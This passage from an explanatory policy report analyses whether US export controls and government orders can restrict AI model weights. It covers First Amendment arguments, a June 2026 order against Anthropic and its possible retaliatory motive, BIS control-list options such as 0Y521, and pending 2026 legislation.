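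Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues the opposite in defending a 2024 Californian safety bill. Unlike source code, weights are not written by people and cannot be read by them, so they do not convey a message from one person to another. Experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin interpreting the weights of a medium-sized model. The government also restricts weights because of what they do, just as it can restrict a program that breaks copy protection. Under the more lenient test that courts usually apply to such restrictions, a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden expression much more than necessary.

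The second argument is more convincing for a file of weights sent to a foreign company than for the June order, which cut people off from a service they used to write, research and ask questions. The essay accepts that the First Amendment gives tools for expression some protection. A ban that ended up covering every user to block some cyberattacks would be hard to call narrow, although the government could reply that Anthropic chose to shut out Americans because it could not check users' nationality.

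Anthropic could also have argued that the June order was unlawful retaliation, a claim that does not depend on whether weights are speech. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order would be unlawful if officials issued it to punish that refusal. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which would have helped the claim. The order's quick withdrawal would have hurt the claim, as would the fact that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in the same month.

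In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are protected speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. Courts have long required such protections where officials license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge, and it put the burden of justifying a refusal on the censor. The June letter offered none of these protections. Lutnick set no deadline for a decision and no standard for Anthropic to meet, and the restriction was to last until he or BIS wrote again.

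ECCN 4E091 raised a smaller First Amendment problem, because it exempted published weights and so applied mainly to private transfers between companies.

### What could restrict weights in December 2026

Since BIS repealed ECCN 4E091 in November, no entry on the control list has specifically covered model weights. Only the general restrictions on unlisted technology, such as embargoes and the controls in part 744, still limit where a US laboratory can send them.

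The government can add to these restrictions fastest by sending an is-informed letter. A letter that covered only weights would avoid the dispute over hosted access. It would also be easier to obey, because a laboratory knows which employees can open the files. BIS could send the same letter to several developers, but each letter would bind only its recipient, and a new company could train an equally capable model without having received one.

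Mayer Brown suggests a more public route, a temporary category on the control list known as 0Y521. BIS uses it for items it has decided to control but has not yet given a permanent entry. The Y stands for the letter of the product group, so weights classed as technology would be 0E521. In January 2020 BIS used the software version for a program that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. A listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it. A listing for model weights would apply to everyone with a covered model, and its technical threshold would be public.

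BIS could also write a new permanent entry and again bring it into force before collecting comments. It would have to decide how to define the models the entry covered. A count of training operations would miss efficient models, and a test of hacking ability would require somebody to run it and keep it up to date. Neither definition would solve a problem that Khawam (2026) raises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, which is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at some other point.

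None of the better-known proposals of 2026 would restore a listed control on weights, though a less prominent bill might:

- **The Remote Access Security Act** would settle whether BIS can regulate remote use of items under its jurisdiction. It was still pending at the end of June. It would strengthen a future order like the one to Anthropic, but would not itself put weights on the list.
- **H.R. 8283** is aimed at foreign adversaries who extract the key features of closed American models, and its findings mention weights. A House committee approved it on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Stopping theft is a different matter from making developers apply for export licences.
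- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act**, a discussion draft, would make large developers submit to audits by licensed private organisations. The Cato Institute's account of it describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but no export licence for weights.
- **An amendment by Representative Brian Mast** would write a licence requirement into the Export Control Reform Act, but for chips sent to countries of concern, as the text of Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, makes clear.

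According to AsiaOne, China published draft export controls in October 2026 that would restrict deploying certain AI models overseas but exempt API access and technology that is already public.
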